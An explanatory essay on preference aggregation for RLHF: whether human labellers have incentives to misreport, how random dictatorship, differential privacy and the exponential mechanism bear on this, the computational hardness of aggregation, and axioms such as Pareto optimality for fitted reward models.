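Suppose half the queries offer a choice between a more and a less detailed response, and the other half between a more and a less cautious one, always with a difference of 1. A model that picks the more detailed response 90% of the time and the more cautious one 30% of the time has an impact of (0.2, −0.1). A labeller with a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on caution gets 0.5 from this model, while a labeller with a weight of 1 on detail and 2 on caution gets 0.

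Welfare is a complicated function of the model's weights but a linear function of the impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex set, so any average of possible impacts is also possible. In the example, the set is a square with each coordinate between −0.25 and 0.25. A single model can produce any impact inside the set, but it can only approach impacts on the edge, such as that of always picking the more detailed response, because getting closer requires ever larger weights.

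### Rules that make honesty safe

In this framework, a mechanism turns everyone's reported weights into an impact, possibly using a lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a classical result to show that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when it amounts to giving each labeller the impact she likes best from a menu. The other people's reports determine the menu, and her own report can't change it.

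This tests a proposed rule without listing the rules that pass. Gibbard's 1977 theorem gives such a list for lotteries that depend only on people's rankings, but nobody has one for rules that may also use the strength of preferences.

Voting by issues is one family of mechanisms that passes the test. Labellers report only which response they prefer on each query, and an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to pick it. A labeller's welfare is a sum over queries, and an honest vote can only help her on each one. Exaggeration achieves nothing because the mechanism doesn't take into account how strongly people care. The family includes majority voting on each query and random dictatorship, where the model picks a response with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

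In earlier examples, people had a reason to lie because the candidate space tied issues together. A model with few weights also ties queries together, but here this gives labellers no reason to lie. The impact determined by the votes is always in the convex set, so the developer never has to repair an infeasible outcome. Labellers also care only about features that the model can act on, so two models with the same impact are worth the same to every labeller, even if their answers differ.

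A developer can therefore implement random dictatorship with one fixed set of weights, instead of training a model for each labeller and drawing one at random for each query. If the target impact lies on the edge of the set, the single model can get arbitrarily close to it.

The equivalence covers only average welfare. On some queries the compiled model may favour a response that nobody prefers, like the linear reward models mentioned earlier, but its choices on other queries would make up the loss to each labeller.

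### Pooled training as a random labeller

Ordinary training can produce such an impact without the developer intending it. For a reward that is linear in features, the condition for the best fit is

average over queries of α × σ(α·θ) = average over queries of α × μ,

where μ is the share of labels that favour the first response. If each response has a feature of its own, this is the Borda equation again. Subtracting the average of α/2 from both sides turns the left side into the model's impact. The right side becomes the impact of a procedure that draws a labeller at random for each query and copies that labeller's answer. Pooled RLHF therefore gives everyone the same welfare as this procedure.

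If labellers always choose the response they prefer, the procedure is a case of voting by issues, so no one can gain by lying. If each labeller's share of the labels is also the same on every query, the procedure is a random dictatorship.

When labels are noisy, a labeller can gain by answering more consistently than she naturally would. Suppose she is one of ten labellers who contribute equally, and she picks her preferred response 73% of the time. By always picking it, she raises the model's chance of picking it by 2.7 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating more in this way is always better for her, so she has no best report.

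Pooling still limits her influence. With eleven labellers, she would control only one eleventh of the labels, however consistent she was. A single liar reversed the outcome in the earlier example of eleven labellers, but there the developer estimated each person's weights separately.

Exaggeration can nevertheless lower welfare by removing information about how strong people's preferences are. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer response A by 0.2 units of utility and 40% prefer B by 2, so B has the higher total utility. With honest, noisy labels, the model picks B 62% of the time, because people with a weak preference for A often choose B by chance. If everyone exaggerates by always choosing their favourite, the model picks A 60% of the time.

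### When the Borda incentive returns

Besides linear utilities and noiseless labels, the guarantee has four conditions:

- The queries in training have the same distribution as those the model will answer.
- The model chooses between two given responses.
- The model samples its choice with the Bradley-Terry probability.
- Each labeller's share of the labels does not depend on anyone's answers.

Training matches averages only over the queries it uses, so it can reward lying when those queries differ from the choices the model faces in use. Suppose labellers compare responses that differ only in detail or only in caution, but in use the model must choose between a response with more of both and one with less of both. One labeller puts a weight of 1 on detail and −2 on caution, so she wants the response with less of both. Nine other labellers split 5 to 4 for more detail and 5 to 4 for more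 caution. If she answers honestly, the model picks the response with more of both 60% of the time, but if she falsely asks for less detail, this falls to 50%.

A developer violates the condition on labelling shares by discarding labellers who often disagree with the rest. A labeller could then protect her influence by agreeing with the majority on queries that matter little to her. Hao and Duan's scheme also violates the condition, because it changes labellers' weights according to their record. Replacing the labels on each query with the majority's choice before fitting does not violate the condition. Halpern and colleagues describe this practice as common in prominent deployments. By the same argument as before, it leads to majority voting on each query.

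A model optimised towards its top-scoring answer no longer samples its answer, and it is no longer restricted to two given responses. In the idealised RLHF solution described earlier, a response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr). This equals the Bradley-Terry probability only if there are two possible responses, the starting model finds them equally likely, and β is 1. Halpern and colleagues note that without a penalty for leaving the starting model, training puts all the probability on the Borda winner.

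Ana's lie shows the difference. Suppose she values a at 1, b at 0.4, c at 0.1 and d at 0. Labels are noiseless, all pairs are equally common, and the starting model gives every response the same probability. Her expected utility is then:

| How the model answers | Ana is honest | Ana lies |
|---|---|---|
| Samples between two given responses | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Always picks the higher-scoring of two given responses | 0.55 | 0.65 |
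| Samples from all four responses, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Samples from all four responses, β = 10 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Always gives the top-scoring of all four responses | 0.40 | 1.00 |

When the model samples between two given responses, its overall chance of picking each response is proportional to that response's Borda count. Sampling this way rewards honesty. Ana's lie takes two of b's 8 points and gives one each to c and d, which she likes less than b, while a stays at 7, so the lie only shifts probability toward responses she likes less. If the model instead always picks the response with the higher score, only the order of the scores matters. Her lie then moves a above b, so the same Borda counts can reward lying.

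With four responses and β = 1, the result also depends on Ana's values. If b were worth 0.9 to her, lying would lower her expected utility from 0.93 to 0.81. At high β, the incentive is much stronger.

Scoring responses differently would not remove the problem in the last row, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies there. Language models usually sample their answers, but they do so from a vast number of possible responses and after training that favours high scores. This puts them closer to the lower rows of the table than to the first, so Wojtowicz and colleagues' theorem gives little assurance about them.

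### The price of random dictatorship

Random dictatorship can choose badly even where it keeps people honest. Suppose one labeller prefers A to B by 10, and nine others prefer B to A by 1 each. A's total utility is higher by 1, but the model picks A only 10% of the time. The expected total utility is therefore 0.4 lower than with a coin toss, while always picking A would make it 0.5 higher.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever fixed chances the labellers have of being drawn, random dictatorship can fall below any given fraction of the best welfare for some preferences. The only exception is when the measure of welfare counts just one person. The earlier guarantee of 1/k of the best welfare doesn't apply because it assumed that nobody values any policy below zero, and here a labeller's welfare is negative whenever the model serves her worse than a coin toss would.

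They also prove a more hopeful bound, in which the loss shrinks as people's weights become more alike. To see how large it is for real preferences, they used four sets of recorded choices:

- In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, given five facts such as the years of life gained and the time spent waiting.
- In the food data, 19 stakeholders of the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices between possible recipients of donated food.
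- Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people which of two groups a vehicle should spare. The groups were made up of 20 types of character.
- Community Alignment contains choices between language-model responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 answers and reduced the text of each response to 15 features.

For each dataset, the analysis estimated every participant's weights from that person's own choices. It then treated the recorded queries as the ones a model would face and compared random dictatorship with the model that maximises total welfare. Because the analysis assumes every recorded choice was honest, it measures welfare loss and does not test whether anyone would lie.

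| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Accuracy on held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so a margin of 0.66 means a split of 83 to 17. Random dictatorship loses more where the margin is smaller. If every query split people 83 to 17 and everyone cared equally, random dictatorship would lose 34% of the best possible welfare, because the model would follow the minority 17% of the time. The actual loss on the kidney data is less than half that, probably partly because evenly split queries matter less to total welfare, since one side's gains roughly cancel the other's losses.

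These figures show the welfare lost under random dictatorship, which is only one honest rule. Majority voting on each query is also strategyproof in this model and would lose no welfare if everyone cared equally, but Wojtowicz and colleagues do not include it in their comparison. One advantage of random dictatorship is that welfare varies less between people than under pooled RLHF or the welfare-maximising model when choices are nearly free of noise. On Community Alignment, however, all three leave some annotators worse off than a coin toss would.

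The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. In a sample of 200 participants, the estimated weights correctly predicted 60.1% of the choices left out of the fitting (last column of the table), which is not much better than guessing. The predictions were also so overconfident that their average log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, was 1.005, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 50%. Errors in the weights can make people look more divided than they are, so the true figure may be smaller than 41.8%.

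Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested the assumption that utilities are linear by adding squared terms. The added terms clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data, and relying on linear utilities when the true ones had squared terms would reduce welfare by at most 4.0% on any dataset.

The assumption of noiseless labels held less well. When people in the kidney study saw the same comparison again, they changed their answer 6.9% of the time. With labels like these, a participant in pooled training could gain somewhat by answering more consistently.

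## Proofs about large populations and small individual influence

In the example of pooled training with noisy labels, one of ten labellers could exaggerate and raise the model's chance of picking her preferred response by 2.7 percentage points. One of a thousand could raise it by only 0.027 points. This suggests a common reply to worries about strategic answers: one person among millions makes too little difference to bother answering falsely. The reply has a precise version, but it depends on how many people the developer asks, not on how many the model serves.

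### Strategyproofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a weaker standard than strategyproofness for mechanisms with many participants. It assumes that everyone else's reports are drawn independently from one probability distribution that gives every possible report some chance. A mechanism is strategyproof in the large if, for any such distribution and any ε > 0, honest reporting comes within ε of the best expected result once there are enough participants. A participant may know the distribution, as a voter may know the polls, but not the others' actual reports.

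The standard separates good rules from bad ones when each participant gets something of her own. In a uniform-price auction of many identical items, all winners pay the same price. A bidder who wants several items can lower that price by understating how much she values the last one. Her effect on the price vanishes as the auction grows, so the rule passes. An auction in which winners pay their own bids fails, because a bidder saves money by bidding less no matter how many rivals she has.

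The Boston mechanism for assigning pupils to schools also fails. It fills places from families' first choices before using their second choices. Suppose schools A, B and C each have room for a third of the pupils, 60% of families list A first, and 40% list B first. One family values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. If it honestly lists A first, it has a 56% chance of A and otherwise gets C, so its expected value is 0.56. If it lists B first, it has an 83% chance of B and an expected value of 0.75, and this advantage from lying is the same in a city of any size.

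Rules that choose one outcome for everybody meet the standard too easily. If such a rule treats people as interchangeable and allows a finite number of reports, its result depends only on how many people submit each report. One person's switch from one report to another is then negligible compared with the chance variation in everyone else's reports. This is why the Borda count, the Kemeny rule and Qiu's majority vote mechanism all meet the standard, although none is strategyproof in general. A developer therefore cannot use the standard to choose between them.

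It also doesn't protect against people who know how others answered. In the earlier example of three tied issues, the other four people were split evenly on each issue, so the fifth person's answer decided the result. A labelling platform that displayed running totals could put people in her position even with thousands of respondents.

### How sampling restores influence

If a developer asks 1,000 people out of a million, each respondent's answer has a weight of a thousandth instead of a millionth. People decide whether to lie after they are asked, so the larger weight is the one relevant to that decision. The average weight across the whole population is still a millionth, since each person has only a one in a thousand chance of being asked.

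The table shows the chance that one person's answer decides a yes/no vote, assuming the other people answer independently. One answer decides the vote when the others split exactly evenly.

| Division of opinion | 1,000 other answers | 1 million other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 2.5% | 0.08% |
| 51:49 | 2.1% | Practically zero |
| 55:45 | 0.02% | Practically zero |

A respondent who knows that opinion divides 51:49 has about a 1 in 50 chance of deciding the result if 1,000 people answer, but she can be sure her answer won't matter if a million do.

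A growing population doesn't reduce this influence, because the sample size that Qiu's theorem requires stays the same. A developer whose model spreads from a million users to a billion has no statistical reason to ask more people, so each respondent would keep the same influence over a decision that affects a thousand times as many users. Respondents also have more influence on subjects that few questions cover. If 40 of 100,000 comparisons concern a rare disease and one labeller answers ten of them, she supplies a quarter of the direct evidence about what people want on that subject.

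### Differential privacy

A developer can also limit each person's influence by design, whatever the others report. Computer scientists developed differential privacy to let organisations publish statistics without revealing much about any individual. A mechanism that uses chance is ε-differentially private if

P(outcome in O, given reports S) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in O, given reports S′)

for every set O of outcomes and any two collections of reports, S and S′, that differ in a single report. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is 1.105, so one person can raise the probability of an outcome from 20% to at most 22.1%.

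*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) shows that people then have little to gain by lying. Suppose a person assigns every outcome a value between 0 and 1. Her expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. A lie can multiply each probability, and therefore the sum, by at most e^ε. Since the sum cannot exceed 1, she gains at most e^ε − 1, or 0.105 in this case. Lecture notes for the University of Pennsylvania's *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) use this kind of bound to define approximate truthfulness.

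The argument works for any preferences and any candidate space, including one that ties issues together.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) derives generalisation from the same inequality. Replacing one sampled person's answer with a true answer from someone else in the same population hardly changes the mechanism's choice. The chosen candidate therefore can't fit the sampled person much better than it fits someone whose answer the mechanism never saw. The expected gap between the candidate's average fit to the sample and its fit to the population is at most e^ε − 1. The argument for honesty instead replaces a person's true answer with a false one from the same person.

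Dwork and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with high probability. If ε is at most τ/2 and the sample contains at least

12 · ln(4/β)/τ²

answers, the two measures of fit differ by more than τ with probability at most β. For a gap of 0.10 and 95% confidence, about 5,300 answers are enough when ε is 0.05. The VC dimension doesn't appear in this formula. However, the bound doesn't show that the chosen candidate is any good. A mechanism that ignored all the answers and drew a candidate blindly would be perfectly private, and its choice would fit the sample and the population about equally badly.

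Privacy also helps when a developer uses the same answers repeatedly. Dwork and colleagues give the example of machine learning competitions run by Kaggle, where entrants tested one model after another on the same hidden data and often scored better on it than on fresh data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) emphasises that differential privacy still gives guarantees when each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones. But the values of ε add up. Ten rounds of training at ε = 0.1 give a total of 1, and the cap on the gain from lying becomes 1.72, which is useless for utilities between 0 and 1. Restoring the original cap would require ε = 0.01 in each round.

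### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism is a general way to get this kind of privacy. It picks each candidate c with probability proportional to

e^((ε/2) · s(c)),

where s(c) is the number of sampled answers that agree with c. One changed answer moves every s(c) by at most 1. This changes a candidate's own weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the total weight of all candidates by at most the same factor, so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

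Suppose ε is 0.1 and two opposite candidates agree with 520 and 480 of 1,000 answers. The exponential mechanism gives the first e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the second, so it chooses the first with probability 0.881. One changed answer can raise this to at most 0.891. Majority vote would certainly choose the first candidate, but at a 500:500 tie, one changed answer could decide the result. Under the exponential mechanism, the same change would move the probability only from 0.5 to 0.525.

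The drawback is a 12% chance of choosing the less popular candidate. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) object in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that McSherry and Talwar give no method for setting ε, even though a lower value improves incentives but worsens the choice. A larger sample eases this trade-off, as the table shows for a 52:48 split.

| Answers | ε | Chance of choosing the more popular candidate | Cap on the gain from lying |
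|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.550 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.881 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | Almost 1 | 0.105 |

More candidates require more answers, because the mechanism can be more likely to choose one of many poor candidates than a single good one. By a standard bound, with probability 1 − δ the mechanism's choice agrees with at most (2/ε) · ln(|C|/δ) fewer sampled answers than the best of the |C| candidates does. Suppose there are thirty yes/no issues and every combination of answers is a candidate. With ε = 0.05 and 10,000 answers, this bound and Dwork and colleagues' theorem together limit the shortfall in population utility to about 0.22 with 95% confidence. Nobody can gain more than 0.051 by lying. If everyone were honest without this protection, majority vote would need only about 1,200 answers to limit the shortfall to 0.20, so the protection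 requires roughly eight times as many answers.

The number of answers required is manageable for thirty issues but not for a large model. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. If each setting is a candidate, the same formula gives more than four trillion answers. The generalisation bound does not depend on the size of the candidate space, but the number of answers needed to find a good candidate does.

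Drawing the candidate may also be intractable. Thirty issues give about a billion candidates, which a computer can list, but a hundred issues give more than 10^30. For some problems, a fast way to make the draw could also be used to find the best candidate quickly. A developer could copy every ballot many times, which widens the gaps between the candidates' scores until the mechanism almost always picks the best one. With the Kemeny rule's scores, a fast draw would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Approximate draws are sometimes much faster, but errors in their probabilities can add to what a voter gains by lying.

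### A resemblance to RLHF

The factor e^(βr) in the idealised RLHF solution has the same form as the exponential mechanism's weights. Suppose the reward r were the average of n labellers' scores, each between 0 and 1. One labeller could then change r by at most 1/n, and each sampled response would be differentially private with ε = 2β/n. With 1,000 labellers and β = 10, ε would be 0.02. With three labellers, as in Ana's example, ε would be 6.7, which is too large to give useful protection.

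Ordinary reward models don't average scores this way, and the difference matters most when people nearly agree. If all 1,000 labellers prefer the same response, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is infinite. If one dissents, the gap falls to ln 999, or about 6.9. The averaging argument therefore doesn't show that ordinary RLHF is private, even with many labellers.

### Small gains can still favour lying

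Limiting how much people can gain by lying doesn't make honesty their best choice. Nissim and colleagues point out that under a private mechanism, every report is about as good as any other, so honesty has no special advantage. They add that a lie can be better than the truth whatever other people do.

The woman in the example of three tied issues is in this position, because an honest "yes" about issue 1 always raises the probability of the candidate she likes less. With 1,000 answers and ε = 0.1, she gains at most about 0.008 by lying, on a scale from 0 to 1, but she loses nothing.

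Many such lies can reverse the result. In the example of medical and legal answers, false answers from half the population turned a 65% match for "detailed on both" into a 60% match for "cautious on both". With 1,000 answers and ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism picks the better-matching candidate almost every time, whether or not this group lies, so the lies still change the outcome. No single member of the group could have made a noticeable difference, so each is nearly indifferent between lying and answering honestly. A slight dislike of lying would keep them honest, but a slight wish to make a point about legal advice would make them lie, and we can't tell from the theorem which will happen.

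Nissim and colleagues propose a fix that makes honesty strictly better than lying. Their mechanism usually makes a private choice, but with a small probability it uses another rule whose only purpose is to punish lies. In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, and each participant attends whichever of the two she prefers. She values her first choice at 3, her second at 2 and her third at 1. If the government chose the pair with the highest total value, she might falsely rank her second choice last to help her first choice get picked.

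Under the repaired mechanism, the government occasionally draws two programmes at random and assigns her to whichever she claimed to prefer. If she has reversed her second and third choices, the draw has a one in three chance of producing that pair, in which case she loses 1. When there is no random draw, she gets either 3 or 2, so with ε = 0.01 a lie gains her at most 0.01. Using the random draw 3% of the time is then enough to make every lie lose on average. For a finite set of outcomes and a suitable objective, Nissim and colleagues prove that the expected loss compared with the best outcome shrinks in proportion to √(ln n/n), where n is the number of participants.

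The repair depends on treating people separately. A random dictatorship would also make liars worse off, but with 1,000 respondents each person has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming the dictator. If the developer used it 3% of the time, a liar would lose at most 0.00003, far less than the woman with tied issues can gain by lying when the vote is close.

A developer could instead give some respondents a personal version of the assistant, based on their answers, for a few weeks. This could reward honesty among people who use the assistant, but not among hired labellers who never use it. The personal version would also have to treat issues separately. If it could only say yes to everything or no to everything, the woman would still prefer the version that her false answer produced.

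Another repair is to add payments that make honest reporting exactly optimal, as *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) does. These resemble VCG payments because the exponential mechanism's probabilities maximise expected total value plus a bonus for randomness that doesn't depend on anyone's report. The earlier objections to charging people for influence still apply. The paper also notes that Nissim and colleagues' conversion loses the privacy property, which is a drawback if people lie because they fear disclosure. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) mentions concerns that personal information could affect access to health insurance or jobs. Such concerns might lead someone to hide her true views on a medical question even if she doesn't care what the model does.

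### Groups and people who answer many questions

McSherry and Talwar describe private mechanisms as automatically resilient to coalitions, but the protection weakens as the coalition grows. If k people change their reports together, the factor becomes e^(kε). For ten people and ε = 0.1 it is 2.72, so the cap on the gain from lying again exceeds the whole range of utility. In the example with 520 and 480 answers, if ten of the first candidate's supporters switched, its chance would fall from 0.881 to 0.731, and if twenty switched, it would fall to 0.5. A developer who expects groups of ten can set ε to 0.01, but then needs ten times as many answers for the same accuracy. Someone who registers under ten names has the same influence as a group of ten.

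A labeller who answers many questions is also like a coalition. Qiu's model draws a new person for every answer, but the 19 stakeholders in the food distribution data made 45 choices each. If a mechanism used ε = 0.1 per answer on such data, ε per person would be 4.5, and one stakeholder could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 90. To get ε = 0.1 per person, the developer would need to use about 0.002 per answer. A candidate that matched 52% of the 855 answers would then beat its opposite only 51% of the time.

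More answers from the same labellers would therefore not solve the problem, although they would tighten Kleine Buening and colleagues' approximate guarantee, which depends on accurate estimates of each labeller's weights. If the total number of answers is fixed, a developer who relies on privacy should ask many people a few questions each.

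## Proofs that the best aggregate is hard to compute

A developer can collect plenty of answers by asking many people a few questions each, but a computer still has to find the candidate that best fits those answers. Some candidate spaces are too hard to search, even though they are simple enough to need only a modest sample.

### Linear yes/no rules

Suppose a developer describes each prompt by d numerical features, such as its length or how closely it relates to medicine. The assistant gives a detailed answer if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold, and a cautious one otherwise. Each choice of weights and threshold is a candidate. The VC dimension of the set of candidates is d + 1, so the required sample size grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

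Qiu's majority vote mechanism has to return the linear rule that agrees with the most answers, and the number of possibilities grows quickly as features are added. With two features, a linear rule can divide 1,000 prompts into "yes" and "no" in at most about a million ways, so a computer can try them all. With ten features, the limit is about 5 × 10^23.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) recounts the history of the problem, which researchers have long known to be NP-hard. Amaldi and Kann showed that it is NP-hard even to guarantee 261/262, or 99.6%, of the best possible agreement. In 2006 Guruswami and Raghavendra, and independently Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami, proved the far stronger result that even if some linear rule agrees with 99% of the answers, it is NP-hard to find one that agrees with 51%. The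 same is true for any figure below 100% in place of 99% and any figure above 50% in place of 51%.

Nobody can strengthen this result much. Either "yes to everything" or "no to everything" agrees with at least half of the answers, so reaching 50% is trivial. If some rule agrees with every answer, a computer can find it quickly by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints, but the problem becomes hard as soon as a few answers don't fit.

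In the bound from the first section, α is the loss that results when the computer misses the best candidate. Here α could be 0.48 even if the sample were perfect and everyone were honest.

The problem remains hard if the computer may return a quadratic rule, which can use squares and products of features. *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2010) shows that finding a quadratic rule that beats 50% is NP-hard even if a linear rule agrees with almost all the answers. The evidence for hardness is weaker when the computer may return any rule at all. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports that nobody has proved NP-hardness for this case. Its own hardness result assumes that no fast method can certify that certain random systems of yes/no equations have no good solution. Most experts find such assumptions plausible,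 but they are a less secure basis than NP-hardness.

All these theorems concern the worst case, and the hardness they prove depends on which answers a linear rule fails to fit. Suppose the majority follows one linear rule on every issue and 20% of people dissent on each. The sampled answers then look like correct labels with random errors. *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (2005) points out that effective algorithms exist for such errors, and that errors placed by an adversary are far more challenging. Real disagreement lies between these two cases, because people divide more on some subjects than on others, but nobody arranges their dissent to defeat the algorithm.

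### The Kemeny rule

The gap between the samples needed and the computation needed is just as wide for rankings. Going from ten outcomes to twenty raises N log N in Qiu's sample bound from 23 to 60, but multiplies the number of possible rankings by about 670 billion.

The difficulty comes from majority cycles. Suppose nine voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so every ranking overrides at least one majority. The table shows how many voters disagree with each ranking on each pair.

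| Ranking | A and B | B and C | A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

The Kemeny rule returns A, B, C, which breaks the cycle by overriding its narrowest majority. That is enough when there are only three options. With many options, the cycles overlap and overriding one majority can break several at once, so the set of overrides with the smallest total margin may not include the narrowest majority in each cycle.

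Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that this problem is NP-hard. Dwork, Kumar, Naor and Sivakumar showed in 2001 that it remains NP-hard with only four ballots, though it is easy with two, since either ballot is a best ranking. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of options, and a developer can't remove it by asking fewer people.

Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved in 2005 that deciding whether an option can come first in a Kemeny ranking is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could send one batch of questions to a solver for NP problems. It is probably harder than the problems in NP, whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Anyone can count a ranking's disagreements, but no known method can always give the public a short proof that no other ranking has fewer.

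Approximation is much easier here than for linear rules. A randomly drawn ballot has on average less than twice the minimum number of disagreements, so the best ballot does too. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved in 2010 that the Borda order has at most five times the minimum. In the first section's election with 23 voters, the Borda order had only 10% more than the minimum.

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy went further in 2007 with an approximation scheme. For any fixed percentage, however small, their algorithm finds a ranking whose disagreements exceed the minimum by at most that percentage, in time polynomial in the number of options. Among the 23 voters, 30 of the 69 pairwise judgments disagree with the Kemeny ranking, so a ranking within 1% of the minimum would disagree with at most another 0.4% of the judgments. The running time rises so steeply as the permitted error shrinks that the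 algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest, but its existence rules out a barrier like the 51% one.

NP-hardness alone is a poor guide to how much a developer would lose. If labellers rank four responses to each prompt and the candidate space is unrestricted, a computer can check all 24 rankings for each prompt separately, even for a million prompts. The approximation results also assume that the rule may return any ranking. A reward model with few parameters can't produce every ranking, so the obstacle it faces is closer to the one for linear rules.

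### What a smooth loss computes instead

Developers rarely try to count disagreements. They minimise a smooth penalty, or loss. If g is the score of the response a labeller chose minus the score of the one she rejected, the Bradley-Terry loss is

log(1 + e^(−g)).

The loss is 0.13 for a correct gap of 2, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 for a gap of 2 in the wrong direction. When scores are a weighted sum of features, the total loss is convex, so an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss can't get stuck at a poor solution.

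But a count of disagreements weighs narrow and wide errors equally, whereas this loss is larger for wide errors and slightly above zero even for correct answers. If every response can have any score, minimising the loss gives the Borda order instead of the Kemeny ranking, as explained earlier. The Borda order does at least rank one response above another whenever everyone prefers it.

Reward models that share weights across responses lose even this property. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They assume that each labeller also ranks responses by such a sum, and prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response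 to another, it scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, the fitted reward produces it.

Their example has six responses, but four are enough. Suppose the features are formality and detail, each measured relative to response C.

| Response | Formality | Detail | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
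| A | 20 | 100 | 0.81 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 2 | −0.01 |

Two labellers value a point of formality and a point of detail equally, so they rank the responses A, B, D, C. A third dislikes formality and doesn't care about detail, so they rank them D, C, B, A. All three prefer D to C. If every labeller compares every pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when a point of formality is worth about 0.021 and a point of detail about 0.004. With these weights, D's extra detail doesn't make up for its lower formality, so C scores higher than D.

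The fitted order has eight disagreements with the three labellers. The first two labellers' own weights would give the order A, B, D, C, which has only five disagreements, so minimizing the loss did not select the best available linear reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When labellers disagree about a pair, a large gap between their scores in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement in effect limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, the pairs with the most influence on the weights are those that differ a lot or whose kind of difference comes up often. C and D differ so little that ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss.

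Ge and colleagues show that the Kemeny rule, which counts disagreements instead of using a smooth loss, can also violate a unanimous preference when restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce. Replacing the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, a common practice, ensures majority consistency but can still break unanimity. Any other linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can fail in the same way, because it treats a unanimous preference the same as a 51:49 split. If the features make it impossible to respect every majority, the rule may override a unanimous one.

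### Larger reward models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists for more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with a single hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided that the network's parameters have a suitable limit. Two features and three labellers are enough for the problem to arise. Their construction places the two responses of the unanimous pair very close together, then adds enough other responses to force the fitted function to slope the wrong way there.

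The construction uses more responses for more flexible models: 8 for polynomials of degree 2, 112 for polynomials of degree 10, and 1,683 for a network of width 10. The theorem therefore shows that every model of fixed size fails on some data, but not how often a large model fails on the data a developer has. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

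They also point out that unanimity becomes unlikely with many labellers, so they have in mind an application where the voters are instead a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation then means that a response can be less helpful and more harmful than another and still score higher.

Choosing the comparisons differently can restore unanimity for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison by an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, minimising a standard convex loss respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs that nobody compared. The only other condition is that at least two voters want different things. Because such data are symmetric, turning the fitted weights towards a voter's own always reduces that voter's share of the loss.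 If the fitted weights violated a unanimous preference, turning them towards every voter's weights at once would be possible and would reduce the total loss, so they could not have been the best fit.

Both conditions on the data matter. Unanimity can fail again if the arrows' lengths vary with direction. Rescaling the arrows to equal length is easy, but covering all directions evenly is much harder when responses have hundreds of features. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons that would take. Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, though they doubt that it is desirable here. When 51% of votes follow one set of weights and 49% follow another, majority consistency requires the reward to match the first set exactly, and many developers would prefer something between the two.

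### What it costs to enforce the axioms

Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear rewards that satisfies both requirements. The rule gives each response a Copeland score, which is the number of other responses it beats by majority, and then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it tries the remaining responses in order of their scores. A linear programme checks whether some weights could put the response there while respecting every unanimous preference and the places already filled. In the example with four responses, the rule produces the ranking A, B, D, C.

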